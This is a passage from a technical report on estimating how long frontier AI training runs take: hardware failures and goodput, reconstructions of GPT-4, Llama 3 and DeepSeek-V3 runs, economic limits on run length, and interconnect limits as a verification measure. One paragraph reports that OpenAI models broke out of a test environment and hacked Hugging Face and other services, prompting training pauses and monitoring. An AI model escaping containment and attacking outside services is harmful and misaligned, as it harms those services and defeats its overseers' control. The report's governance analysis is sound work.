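The rows about servers reflect that developers often split each matrix among the eight chips of one server, which makes a server with seven working chips awkward to use. Operators also tend to treat the server as one unit. On Delta, they reset the whole server to clear a fault in a single GPU, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). These rows are pessimistic because an owner short of chips could combine the good parts of several broken servers. The monthly rate is the upper end of the 2 to 5 percent that IBM reported for its AI clusters, as cited in *ReviveMoE*. IBM could get much of that hardware repaired.

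A run never finishes if λT₀ is 1 or more, because the chips wear out before they deliver enough chip-time. Shrinkage is therefore a serious problem for a small cluster that needs years to finish a run, but it adds at most a week to the reference run.

### Goodput in a covert cluster

All the measurements above come from clusters with open access to parts, engineers and the chip maker's support. There is no public record of failures in a covert cluster, so an estimate has to combine measured rates with assumptions about the owner.

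| | Measured in known clusters | Unknown for a covert cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Spares | ByteDance plans for 0.4% of machines; K2 and Lablup kept 5–6% | Whether the owner set any aside |
| Staff and software | Llama 3 needed significant manual work only three times in 54 days | Whether the owner has comparable recovery software and people to run it |
| Repair | Many of IBM's failures needed the vendor | Whether anyone can repair the chips, and how quickly |

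Repair time determines how many spares are enough. The reference cluster would have nearly ten interruptions a day. If each one took a server out of use for a day, about ten of the cluster's 2,500 servers, or 0.4 percent, would be missing at any time. If repairs took a month, about 290 servers, or 12 percent, would be missing. In both cases, the missing servers reduce N, not G. Most interruptions don't require a repair, so the real numbers should be lower, but they would still grow in proportion to repair time.

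The next table applies the earlier formulas to the reference run, using the best checkpoint interval for each row. The first two rows are close to what Meta has achieved. The save and restart times in the last two rows are assumptions.

| Cluster | Time between interruptions | Pause to save | Restart | G | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of Meta's later job, fast recovery | 4.2 hours | 2.4 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.96 | 76 days |
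| Llama 3's failure rate | 2.5 hours | 2.4 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.92 | 80 days |
| Llama 3's failure rate, slow storage and recovery | 2.5 hours | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 0.74 | 99 days |
| Twice that failure rate, slow storage and recovery | 1.25 hours | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 0.60 | 122 days |

For a well-supported cluster of about 20,000 chips, a reasonable range for G is **0.90 to 0.97**, which gives a run of 75 to 81 days. For a poorly supported one, it is **0.60 to 0.85**, or 86 to 122 days. Google achieved 0.85 before it changed its recovery method. G could be even lower, as it was for OPT-175B, but an owner who could assemble 20,000 chips would have a strong reason to fix the problem, and much of the fix would be in software.

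Operators can also improve quickly. Engineers at a research cluster in Shanghai restarted early jobs by hand and lost a lot of progress, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). For a model they trained a month later, they saved checkpoints more often and made the software save its work before a planned stop. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, so removing a few bad machines early could prevent much of the trouble. A poorly supported cluster may therefore start near 0.60 and finish well above that.

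## Checking the formula against GPT-4, Llama 3 and later runs

With the values assumed for the reference run, U = 0.40 and G = 0.90, the formula comes within 4 percent of the run lengths implied by the published chip-hours for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it gives 87 days, compared with a leaked figure of 90 to 100 days. The table labels each input as disclosed by the developer, leaked, or estimated by outsiders. The unlabeled chip speeds come from Nvidia, and the other unlabeled figures are calculated.

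| | GPT-4 | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 2.1×10^25 (estimated) | 3.8×10^25 (disclosed) | 3.3×10^24 (from disclosed parameters and tokens) |
| Chips | about 25,000 A100s (leaked) | up to 16,384 H100s (disclosed) | 2,048 H800s (disclosed) |
| Rated 16-bit speed per chip | 312 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s |
| Chip-hours | 54–60 million | 30.84 million (disclosed) | 2.664 million (disclosed) |
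| Length at full rated speed | 31 days | 27 days | 19 days |
| Actual length | 90–100 days (leaked) | 78 days (chip-hours / chips) | 54 days (chip-hours / chips) |
| Share of rated speed achieved (U × G) | 0.31–0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length from the formula | 87 days | 75 days | 52 days |

The three runs used different chips and very different models, but in each run the chips averaged about a third of their rated speed. The reference run would take 81 days at the assumed 36% of rated speed, or 84 days at 35%.

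### GPT-4

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or the hardware it used. In the paid newsletter article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) described both from what they called "many sources". Reposts such as Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* give the training figures as about 2.15×10^25 FLOP on roughly 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent utilization.

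These numbers are consistent with each other. The formula gives 100 days at 32 percent utilization and 89 days at 36 percent. But whoever compiled the figures may have calculated one of them from the others, so the agreement doesn't show that they are right. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a similar estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, but that doesn't confirm them either, because Epoch AI calculated it from the reported hardware and training time.

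The leaked utilization also seems to include downtime. According to the repost, it was low partly because of an "absurd number of failures" that forced restarts from checkpoints. If it does include downtime, 32 to 36 percent is already U × G, and applying a goodput of 0.90 would count the downtime twice and wrongly give 104 days at the middle of the range.

The number of chips is also in doubt, with other accounts putting it at 20,000 or even 10,000 A100s. With the default values, the run would take 108 days on 20,000 chips and 216 on 10,000. OpenAI first used the same system to train GPT-3.5, which was available by mid-March 2022, and it finished GPT-4 that August. That leaves at least five months for GPT-4, and more if GPT-3.5 was ready well before its release, so the known dates don't settle how many chips were used.

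### Llama 3

Llama 3 is a much better test because Meta disclosed the parameters, tokens, chips and chip-hours. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that reproduces Meta's description of the models, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. The formula gives 75 days, which is close, but some agreement was expected because the assumed utilization and goodput came largely from Meta's reports.

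Meta's figures don't match exactly. At the reported 41 percent utilization and 90 percent effective training time, the run should have taken 28.9 million chip-hours, 6 percent fewer than Meta lists. Attention may explain the gap, because Meta's figure for C leaves it out. Attention would add at most 7 percent to C, including the 800 billion tokens Meta used to lengthen the context. That would close the gap if Meta counts attention when it calculates utilization.

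The formula does badly on Meta's smaller Llama 3 models, which are a harder test. Meta also trained these models on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Chip-hours from the formula | Chip-hours reported | Implied U × G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 29.6 million | 30.84 million | 0.35 |
| 70 billion parameters | 4.9 million | 7.0 million | 0.25 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 million | 1.46 million | 0.14 |

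Attention explains a little of this, since it takes a larger share of the computation in narrower models. The smaller models also give each chip less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data, and Meta had less reason to tune them. The reported hours may also include extra work. Whatever the cause, the formula can badly underestimate the training time for a developer's smaller models if it uses values of U and G measured on the largest one.

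### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, or 54.2 days on 2,048 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a rate of 272.8 billion tokens per day, at which 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54.3 days.

Dividing 2.664 million chip-hours by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total by multiplying a steady training rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours its chips were in use. If so, the total leaves out interruptions, and 54 days is a minimum. DeepSeek also reports that pre-training took less than two months, so interruptions took up at most about a tenth of that time.

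The default values give 52 days partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The assumed utilization of 0.40 is higher than DeepSeek's 0.35, which shortens the estimate, but the formula also subtracts 10 percent for downtime that the chip-hours probably don't include, which lengthens it.

The full training process took 2.788 million chip-hours. The stages after pre-training accounted for only 124,000 of those, or two and a half days on the same cluster.

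### Runs since 2025

The public evidence on xAI's Grok 3 is mostly dates. The company had its first 100,000 H100s running in early September 2024 and had finished pre-training by January. An xAI employee said Grok 3 took ten times as much computation as Grok 2, and a company chart showed Grok 2's computation slightly above GPT-4's. If Grok 2 took 3×10^25 FLOP, Grok 3 took about 3×10^26, and the formula gives 98 days, about three weeks less than the four months available.

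Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave the ratio as 15 instead of ten. At that ratio, the run would have taken 146 days, which is possible only if it started almost as soon as the chips were ready and continued until the end of January. Musk may have meant the number of chips. This check doesn't rely on any reported duration, but it is rough because the estimate for Grok 2 was read off a chart.

xAI later doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, but installing the second half took another 92 days, so those chips were ready in December at the earliest. An analyst could easily assume all 200,000 were available from the start, which would give a run of only 49 days.

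Reflection's Beam, from November 2026, has better data on hardware. At the company's 18 percent utilization, 3.3×10^24 FLOP of pre-training on 6,144 GB300s would take about 15 days, plus any time the cluster was stopped. This prediction doesn't test the formula, because it starts from Reflection's own measurement of speed.

The largest American laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic has given an upper limit on computation for most of its 2026 models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That cost could correspond to anything from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, depending on the chip rental price, number format and utilization. It could also correspond to 10 million or 40 million chip-hours, which would be 21 or 83 days on 20,000 chips.

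Because developers disclose so little, some estimates are based on other estimates. The startup Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent as much computation as GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated 8.4×10^24 FLOP from its own GPT-4 estimate, then raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection had reported that amount for Inflection-2, which the new model outperformed. The result depends partly on the leaked hardware figures for GPT-4.

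### Why runs take longer than the formula predicts

The formula assumes that the same number of chips work at a constant rate throughout the run. Real runs differ from this in several ways besides hardware failure.

**The cluster can grow during a run.** *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists one stage of pre-training on 8,192 chips and two on 16,384. The whole run would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, and the same work takes twice as long on 8,192. If a share x of the chip-hours ran on the smaller cluster, the run therefore lasted 78 × (1 + x) days. In a reply to the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch AI researcher cites Llama 3 as an example of runs that take up to 90 days. A 90-day run would fit if x were about 15 percent. N in the formula should be the average number of chips, but outsiders often know only the highest number.

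Developers may also replace the chips during a run. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the post's author that OpenAI did this while training GPT-4 and that the change made the run longer, but nobody has confirmed this.

**The batch starts small.** Large batches early in training can make a run unstable, so Meta began Llama 3 with 4 million tokens per batch. It doubled the batch after 252 million tokens and again after 2.87 trillion. Smaller batches mean larger pipeline bubbles. If Meta had used all 16,384 chips from the start, with the eight slices per group assumed earlier, each step at the 8-million-token batch would have been about 10 percent less efficient. That would have lengthened the run by less than two days, an effect small enough to ignore in most estimates. The leaked account of GPT-4 describes a similar increase over "a number of days", up to 60 million tokens.

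Training sometimes produces a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. If the model doesn't recover, engineers return to a checkpoint from before the spike and continue with different data or settings. Returning to a week-old checkpoint adds a week to the run, even if no hardware fails. Recent disclosed runs have mostly avoided such rollbacks. Meta saw few loss spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene, and DeepSeek reports no rollbacks. But developers who had to restart many times may be less willing to publish the details.

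Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day, because higher midday temperatures made the chips adjust their clock speed. Over 81 days, this would change the training time by a day or so at most.

**Developers sometimes pause training on purpose.** Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 23, 2026) covers the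 return to frontier training under stronger containment. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some advanced training.

A two-week stop would lengthen the reference run from 81 days to 95. OpenAI's pause probably delayed any one model by less than that, because it applied to reinforcement learning and the company could use the chips for other work. A pause should count as extra days in T rather than as a lower G, because its length doesn't depend on the size of the run.

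OpenAI's new safeguards also use chips. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computation as the model output it checks. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with 100 answers, monitoring would add 40 units of computation to the original 260, or 15 percent. If half of the reference run's computation were this kind of reinforcement learning, the run would take about six days longer. OpenAI's staff also have to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, so short unplanned stops may become more common.

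All of these delays depend on the developer's choices or luck, and a competent developer could avoid most of them. An estimate of the shortest possible run should leave them out.

### How long frontier runs last

Chips have become much faster since GPT-4, but developers have used the speed to train larger models. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. That is one every 1.3 days, or about 70 in the time GPT-4 took to train.

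Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 1.3 to 1.5). Its researchers fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, using the 38 models that were among the five largest by computation when published and had training times available. They also estimate that runs longer than about 8.6 months don't make economic sense (90 percent interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

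Taken literally, this trend means that a frontier run finishing now lasts about seven and a half months, which seems too long. None of the runs reconstructed above took much more than 100 days, unless GPT-4 used far fewer chips than the leak suggests. Anthropic's upper limit of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s only 33 days at the default values. The trend may still hold for the largest runs, whose developers publish the least.

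### The argument for a longest run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the economic limit by considering a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later lets the developer buy better chips for the same money but leaves less time to train. At some point, the gain from waiting balances the loss of training time.

If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline D delivers

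computation per dollar = H₀e^(gS) × (D − S)

where H₀ is what a dollar buys today. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(D − S) = 1. The best length for the run, D − S, is therefore

**L = 1 / g**

Faster progress means shorter runs, because a run that starts early is soon overtaken by later ones. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the rate of progress, g, at 0.281 a year for chips, which gives a run length of 3.6 years. Better algorithms also shorten runs, since a later run can get more out of each operation, and their rate of progress is added to the rate for chips. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, unless the developer can add new chips during the run.

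| What improves over time | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips and algorithms, at Epoch AI's newer rates | 8.6 months |

The last row follows from Epoch AI's current estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 1.10 and 0.30. They add up to 1.40, so the formula gives 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI leaves out growing budgets because it thinks developers can connect new chips to a run already under way.

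Results fall off gradually on either side of the limit L. By the same equation, a run of length ℓ delivers (ℓ/L) × e^(1 − ℓ/L) of the best possible result. A run of half the ideal length delivers 82 percent, and one twice the ideal length delivers 74 percent. With L at 8.6 months, a developer who trained for 17 months would lose about a quarter of what the money could have bought, which is a large loss but one that other considerations could easily outweigh.

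### Evidence against it

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the theory on past runs. In 2023, the author started with 746 runs from Epoch AI's data but could use only 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length. The longest, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeded the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months at the time, but not the other versions.

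The theory was worse at explaining how developers decide. The average run used a chip model that had been out for 2.5 years, and so got about half as much speed per dollar as it could have. Developers who timed their runs to get the best chips for their money would have used new ones. The theory also predicts that longer runs will use worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, but they didn't. The EleutherAI members said that they and other researchers don't plan this way, because progress in hardware and algorithms is too hard to forecast.

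The author is more than 95 percent confident that the theory doesn't describe past decisions, but still finds its upper limits plausible. The evidence supports both conclusions, though many of the 95 runs were small, and a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips has more reason to think about timing. The post also cites a strong correlation between a run's length and its total computation per dollar, but this is weak evidence because that total is speed per dollar multiplied by length.

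The Epoch AI researcher who replied still considers a limit of about a year convincing, but agrees that developers mostly weigh the model's continuing improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. That tradeoff would usually make runs shorter than the theoretical limit.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* raised two other objections. The first was that Nvidia introduces a new design only every two years and most are incremental, so a delay of a few months often gains nothing. The second was that the calculation ignores electricity. Electricity costs matter for cheap consumer chips but hardly at all for an H100, which costs around $31,000. Running one at 700 watts for a year costs about $600 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1,200 with a generous allowance for cooling.

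On the Alignment Forum copy of *The longest training run*, another reader argued that data may be scarcer than computation and that developers will build on models they have already trained. Building on an earlier model reduces C, which shortens the run regardless of the economic limit.

### A developer who can't buy newer chips

With a fixed stock of chips, waiting brings no better hardware, so the 0.30 for chips drops out of the formula. Algorithms can still improve, and if they do so threefold a year, L is 1/1.10 years, or 10.9 months. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold a year, which gives an L of 17 months at the low end and 6.7 months at the high end.

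The fixed deadline is also unrealistic for such a developer, who may simply want to finish as early as possible. The answer turns out to be the same. If the run would take T₀ with today's algorithms, waiting for a time S and then training takes

S + T₀e^(−gS)

in total. Waiting helps only if T₀ is longer than 1/g. In that case the developer should wait until improved algorithms have cut the run to 1/g, and then start.

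The reference run takes 81 days, far less than 10.9 months, so its owner gains nothing by waiting. Matching Grok 4's computation on the same 20,000 chips would take 2.2 years if the owner started at once. The owner could instead wait almost ten months, train for 10.9 months with better algorithms, and have an equally good model after 1.7 years, half a year sooner.

All of this assumes the owner can use improved algorithms as fast as the field produces them. An agreement that slowed or restricted AI research would weaken the reason to wait. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, L would be 2.5 years, and even the 2.2-year run should start immediately. A verifier therefore can't assume that an isolated developer with few chips would give up on a run just because it would take longer than 8.6 months.

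## What slower links between chips cost

The range of 0.30 to 0.50 for U assumes a fast interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data. A standard H100 server has about 400 Gbit/s of network bandwidth per chip, or 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. U is lower for an owner who has the chips but not the matching network equipment. The loss is usually smaller than the drop in bandwidth, because chips can exchange data while they calculate. A large run at one site probably keeps 60 to 90 percent of its speed with 100 Gbit/s per chip, and 30 to 70 percent with 25 Gbit/s.

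### What the chips exchange in each step

Suppose the reference run trains a model of Llama 3's size and shape on 20.6 trillion tokens, which takes 5×10^25 FLOP. With Meta's layout, the cluster holds 156 copies of the model, each spread over 128 chips. Each copy uses tensor parallelism inside each eight-chip server and pipeline parallelism across its 16 servers. With 16 million tokens per batch and a utilization of 0.40, each step takes 4.9 seconds.

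During that time, each chip receives three kinds of data:

| Data | Comes from | Amount per step | Average bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results of matrix multiplications | The other chips in the server | 185 GB | 302 Gbit/s |
| Gradients, the corrections from the backward pass | Chips that hold the same part of the model in other copies | 12.7 GB | 21 Gbit/s |
| Activations, the intermediate results passed between layers, and their corrections | Neighboring pipeline groups | 6.7 GB | 11 Gbit/s |

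Tensor parallelism needs by far the most bandwidth. Inside the model, each token is a list of 16,384 two-byte numbers, and the chips in a server have to merge their partial results for every token four times per layer. They can't start the next multiplication until the merged result arrives. Inside an H100 server, where links carry 450 gigabytes a second, this traffic takes 0.4 seconds per step. Over a 400 Gbit/s network it would take 3.7 seconds, and the chips would spend most of that time waiting. As long as tensor parallelism stays within a server, slow links between servers delay only the gradients and activations that cross them.

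The activation figure assumes eight slices of the model per pipeline group, as in the earlier example. Fewer slices would reduce traffic but lengthen the pipeline bubble.

### How long an all-reduce takes

The copies of the model combine their gradients in an all-reduce, which adds up everyone's numbers and gives everyone the total. One way is to make each chip responsible for adding up one share of the gradients. Each chip first receives the other copies' numbers for its share, then receives the finished totals for all the other shares. In each phase it receives almost as much data as its full set of gradients, so

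**all-reduce time ≈ 2 × gradient bytes per chip / bandwidth per chip**

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that the chips need at least this much unless network switches do some of the adding, which can roughly halve the amount.

In the example, each chip holds 1/128 of 405 billion parameters, or 3.2 billion. Its gradients, at two bytes each, take up 6.3 gigabytes, and the all-reduce moves twice that.

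If communication overlaps completely with computation, the step takes as long as the slower of the two. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* uses this rule. With no overlap, the step takes the sum of the two times. The table shows both cases, assuming computation takes 4.9 seconds.

| Bandwidth per chip | Gradients | Activations | Step time | Retained fraction | Reference run |
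|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 0.25 s | 0.13 s | 4.9–5.3 s | 0.93–1.00 | 81–88 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 4.9–6.5 s | 0.76–1.00 | 81–107 days |
| 25 Gbit/s | 4.1 s | 2.2 s | 6.2–11.1 s | 0.44–0.79 | 103–184 days |

If communication fully overlaps with computation, it adds no time to a training step until bandwidth falls below about 32 Gbit/s per chip. Below that, step time rises in inverse proportion to bandwidth. At 10 Gbit/s, a step would take 15.5 seconds and the run would take at least 257 days.

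Real runs slow down sooner than that. A chip can't send a layer's final gradients until the last microbatch has passed back through that layer, so much of the gradient traffic comes late in the step, when little computation is left to overlap with it. Real links also deliver less than their rated speed.

### Why a larger batch helps, and where that stops

Dividing the all-reduce time by the computation time gives

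**gradient time / computation time ≈ (2/3) × (P × U / bandwidth per chip) / tokens per copy**

Model size cancels out of the ratio of gradient traffic to arithmetic, because a larger model needs proportionally more of both. The ratio depends on how many tokens each copy of the model processes between synchronizations. Doubling the batch on the same chips halves the gradient traffic per token, but activation traffic per token stays the same because every token still has to pass through every layer.

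Without tensor or pipeline parallelism, the batch would have to be very large. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), each H100 needs 2,475 tokens per step to hide its gradient traffic when it computes at full rated speed. At 40 percent utilization it needs 990, or about 20 million tokens across 20,000 chips. With 100 Gbit/s links the batch would have to be 79 million tokens, and with 25 Gbit/s links, 317 million. A B200 needs about 5,625 tokens at full speed, because it is 2.25 times as fast as an H100 but the links between servers are no faster.

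Developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely. Each step estimates the best correction from a sample of text, and once the estimate is precise enough, more text adds little. The batch size at which this starts to happen is the **critical batch size**. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite an approximation from earlier research:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch / batch)

The number of tokens needed to reach a given quality is then proportional to 1 + batch / critical batch. A run at the critical batch size needs twice as many tokens as one with very small batches, and a run at three times the critical size needs four times as many. Larger batches reduce the time lost to slow links but raise C.

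Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on model size. Epoch AI gives their result as 17.75 × tokens^0.47, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the coefficient as 22.91. For 20.6 trillion training tokens, these formulas give critical batch sizes of 32 million and 41 million tokens. Either would let the reference run double its batch and halve its gradient traffic per token, but not reach the hundreds of millions of tokens that pure data parallelism would need on slow links. Both estimates are rough because they extrapolate from models hundreds of times smaller.

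*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that, in models with one billion and seven billion parameters, the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly, and then levels off during training. Slow links therefore cause the most delay early in a run. If the reference run used 8-million-token batches for its first 2.87 trillion tokens, as Meta did for most of that period, the extra gradient traffic would add about nine days at 25 Gbit/s, even with full overlap. At 100 Gbit/s with full overlap, it would add no time.

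### A model of the best clusters

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how large a three-month run could get before data movement slowed it down. Their simulator tries every way of dividing a model among the chips and picks the fastest. It accounts for the time each chip spends reading its own memory as well as traffic between chips.

For ordinary dense models on H100s, they find that utilization starts to fall at about 2×10^28 FLOP. They count it as falling once chips drop below 80 percent of what one chip could sustain alone. The reference run is 400 times smaller than that threshold.

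A second limit, at about 2×10^31 FLOP, comes from latency, the delay before a message arrives however short it is. Signals have to pass through the layers in order, so a step can't take less than

4 × number of layers × latency per operation

The factor of 4 covers two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. Larger models need more steps, and eventually the steps no longer fit into three months, no matter how many chips are added. For the reference run, with about 126 layers and the 9 microseconds that the researchers assume, the minimum step time is 4.5 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the actual step time.

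These limits apply to well-equipped clusters that never fail, and they depend heavily on batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly with run size. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' faster growth instead, the fall in utilization moved from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP. An even more optimistic rule from DeepSeek moves it to 3×10^33 FLOP.

The model can also be used to check the worked example. In the researchers' simplified formula, the first limit is proportional to the fourth power of network bandwidth times the square of the batch size. They assumed 400 Gbit/s per chip and batches of 4 million tokens. With batches of 16 million tokens, the limit falls to the size of the reference run at about 45 Gbit/s per chip. That is close to the 32 Gbit/s calculated above, although the formula divides the work differently. Both results suggest 100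 Gbit/s can be enough for a well-tuned run of this size, but 25 Gbit/s is not.

### Measured and simulated slowdowns

*RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulates training Llama 3's largest model with 400 or 200 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per server, keeping the batch size fixed as the cluster grows. Halving the bandwidth made no difference on up to 2,048 chips, but on 4,096 it made training take 1.64 times as long. This would happen if communication fully overlapped with computation, so that it slowed training only when it took longer than the computation. With a fixed batch, doubling the number of chips halves each chip's computation but not its gradient traffic, so at the lower bandwidth, communication that took 82 percent of the computation time on 2,048 chips would take 164 percent on 4,096.

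*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) uses recorded traces to calculate how training time depends on the network. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 chips, training slowed rapidly as bandwidth fell below 200 Gbit/s and sped up little as it rose above 800 Gbit/s. Bandwidth mattered more than latency within the range of current data centers. The 200 Gbit/s threshold is much higher than the worked example suggests, which is a reason to distrust the assumption of full overlap.

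*TRANSIT* (2026) also reports a slowdown when each network card is reduced from 400 to 100 Gbit/s. Speed fell to 67 percent of its original level in a test on 24 chips, and to 42 percent in a test on 16 chips that also used tensor parallelism. These clusters are tiny, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier run with large batches and a carefully tuned layout.

*Holmes*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), has the most useful measurements at 25 Gbit/s. They trained two models on A100 servers, first with 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand, a network built for supercomputers, and then with 25 Gbit/s Ethernet. The table shows training speed on Ethernet as a share of the speed on InfiniBand.

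| Model and batch size | 32 chips | 48 chips | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 billion parameters, 768 texts | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| 3.6 billion parameters, 1,536 texts | 70% | 64% | 73% |
| 7.5 billion parameters, 1,536 texts | 73% | 65% | 70% |
| 7.5 billion parameters, 2,688 texts | 77% | 74% | 81% |

Cutting bandwidth eightfold reduced speed by between a fifth and a half, and larger batches made the slowdown smaller in every case. Part of the slowdown arose because the Ethernet cards, unlike the InfiniBand cards, could not read another server's memory directly. In one test, a different network with the same 200 Gbit/s rating as InfiniBand reached only 81 percent of its speed. H100s would probably slow down more at 25 Gbit/s, because they compute about three times as fast as A100s and so need data sooner.

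Slower links between chips inside a server also reduce performance. DeepSeek built a cluster of 10,000 A100s using a cheaper version of the chip that connects through the server's ordinary PCIe slots. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that the cluster achieved 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 servers at about half the construction cost. The comparison covers the whole design, so the links may not account for all of the 20 percent shortfall.

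Communication can slow training even on a good network. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 H100s. Each chip processed two texts of 4,096 tokens per step, stored only part of the model, and fetched the rest from other chips when needed. Speed per chip fell by 37 percent as the number of chips grew from 128 to 2,048, because communication took longer while each chip's computation stayed the same. Also splitting the model's matrices among chips made training on 2,048 chips 53 percent faster, recovering much of the loss.

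Power per chip fell only from 658 to 620 watts as the chips slowed down. A verifier who measures a data center's power therefore can't tell whether its chips are training at full speed or waiting for data.

Slow links are likely to slow mixture-of-experts models more, because these models send extra traffic between experts. Sul, Lim and colleagues (2025) report in *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* that communication can take nearly half the time in the expert layers. If communication took half of a layer's time and didn't overlap with other work, links a quarter as fast would make the layer take 2.5 times as long.

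### Limiting links as a verification measure

If training needs fast links and other uses of AI chips don't, a verifier could limit the bandwidth between chips while still allowing them to run finished models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea under the supervision of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link and recorded the traffic between the servers.

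| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a small mixture of experts | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | about 10 kB/s |

The researchers propose a limit of one megabyte a second, which is enough for all the finished models they tested. A real system would need an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit. Their monitor also flagged training in which the servers synchronized only every 500 steps.

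Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured how much traffic training produces. They suggest a slowdown of 100 times as an example of what a reasonable limit would do, but they did not measure the slowdown. It would be far larger for ordinary synchronous training. In the worked example, the eight chips of a server together receive 155 gigabytes from other servers in each step. If the server could receive only one megabyte a second, each step would take 43 hours, and the reference run would take about 7,000 years.

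The experiment supports the basic idea, but it used only four chips, far fewer than a production data center has. The prototype also relies on the owner to report traffic honestly, so a real system would need measurements that the owner can't alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how well a limit would work for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model to generate answers.

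### A range for weakly linked clusters

For a synchronous run on about 20,000 H100-class chips at one site, with normal links inside each server, reasonable ranges are:

| Bandwidth per chip between servers | Retained fraction | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | **0.60–0.90** | 90–136 days |
| 25 Gbit/s | **0.30–0.70** | 116–271 days |

The retained fraction multiplies U. The upper ends are below the worked example's results for full overlap because real runs never achieve full overlap. The lower ends allow for a mixture of experts, a small batch or poor tuning. At 100 Gbit/s, the lower end is above the worst result in *TRANSIT* because a team able to run 20,000 chips would choose a layout suited to its network. The 25 Gbit/s range is lower than Yang and colleagues' measurements because H100s need data faster than A100s do. No public measurement covers a cluster of this size on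 links this slow, so both ranges are judgments based on small tests and calculations.

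## Splitting one run across distant sites

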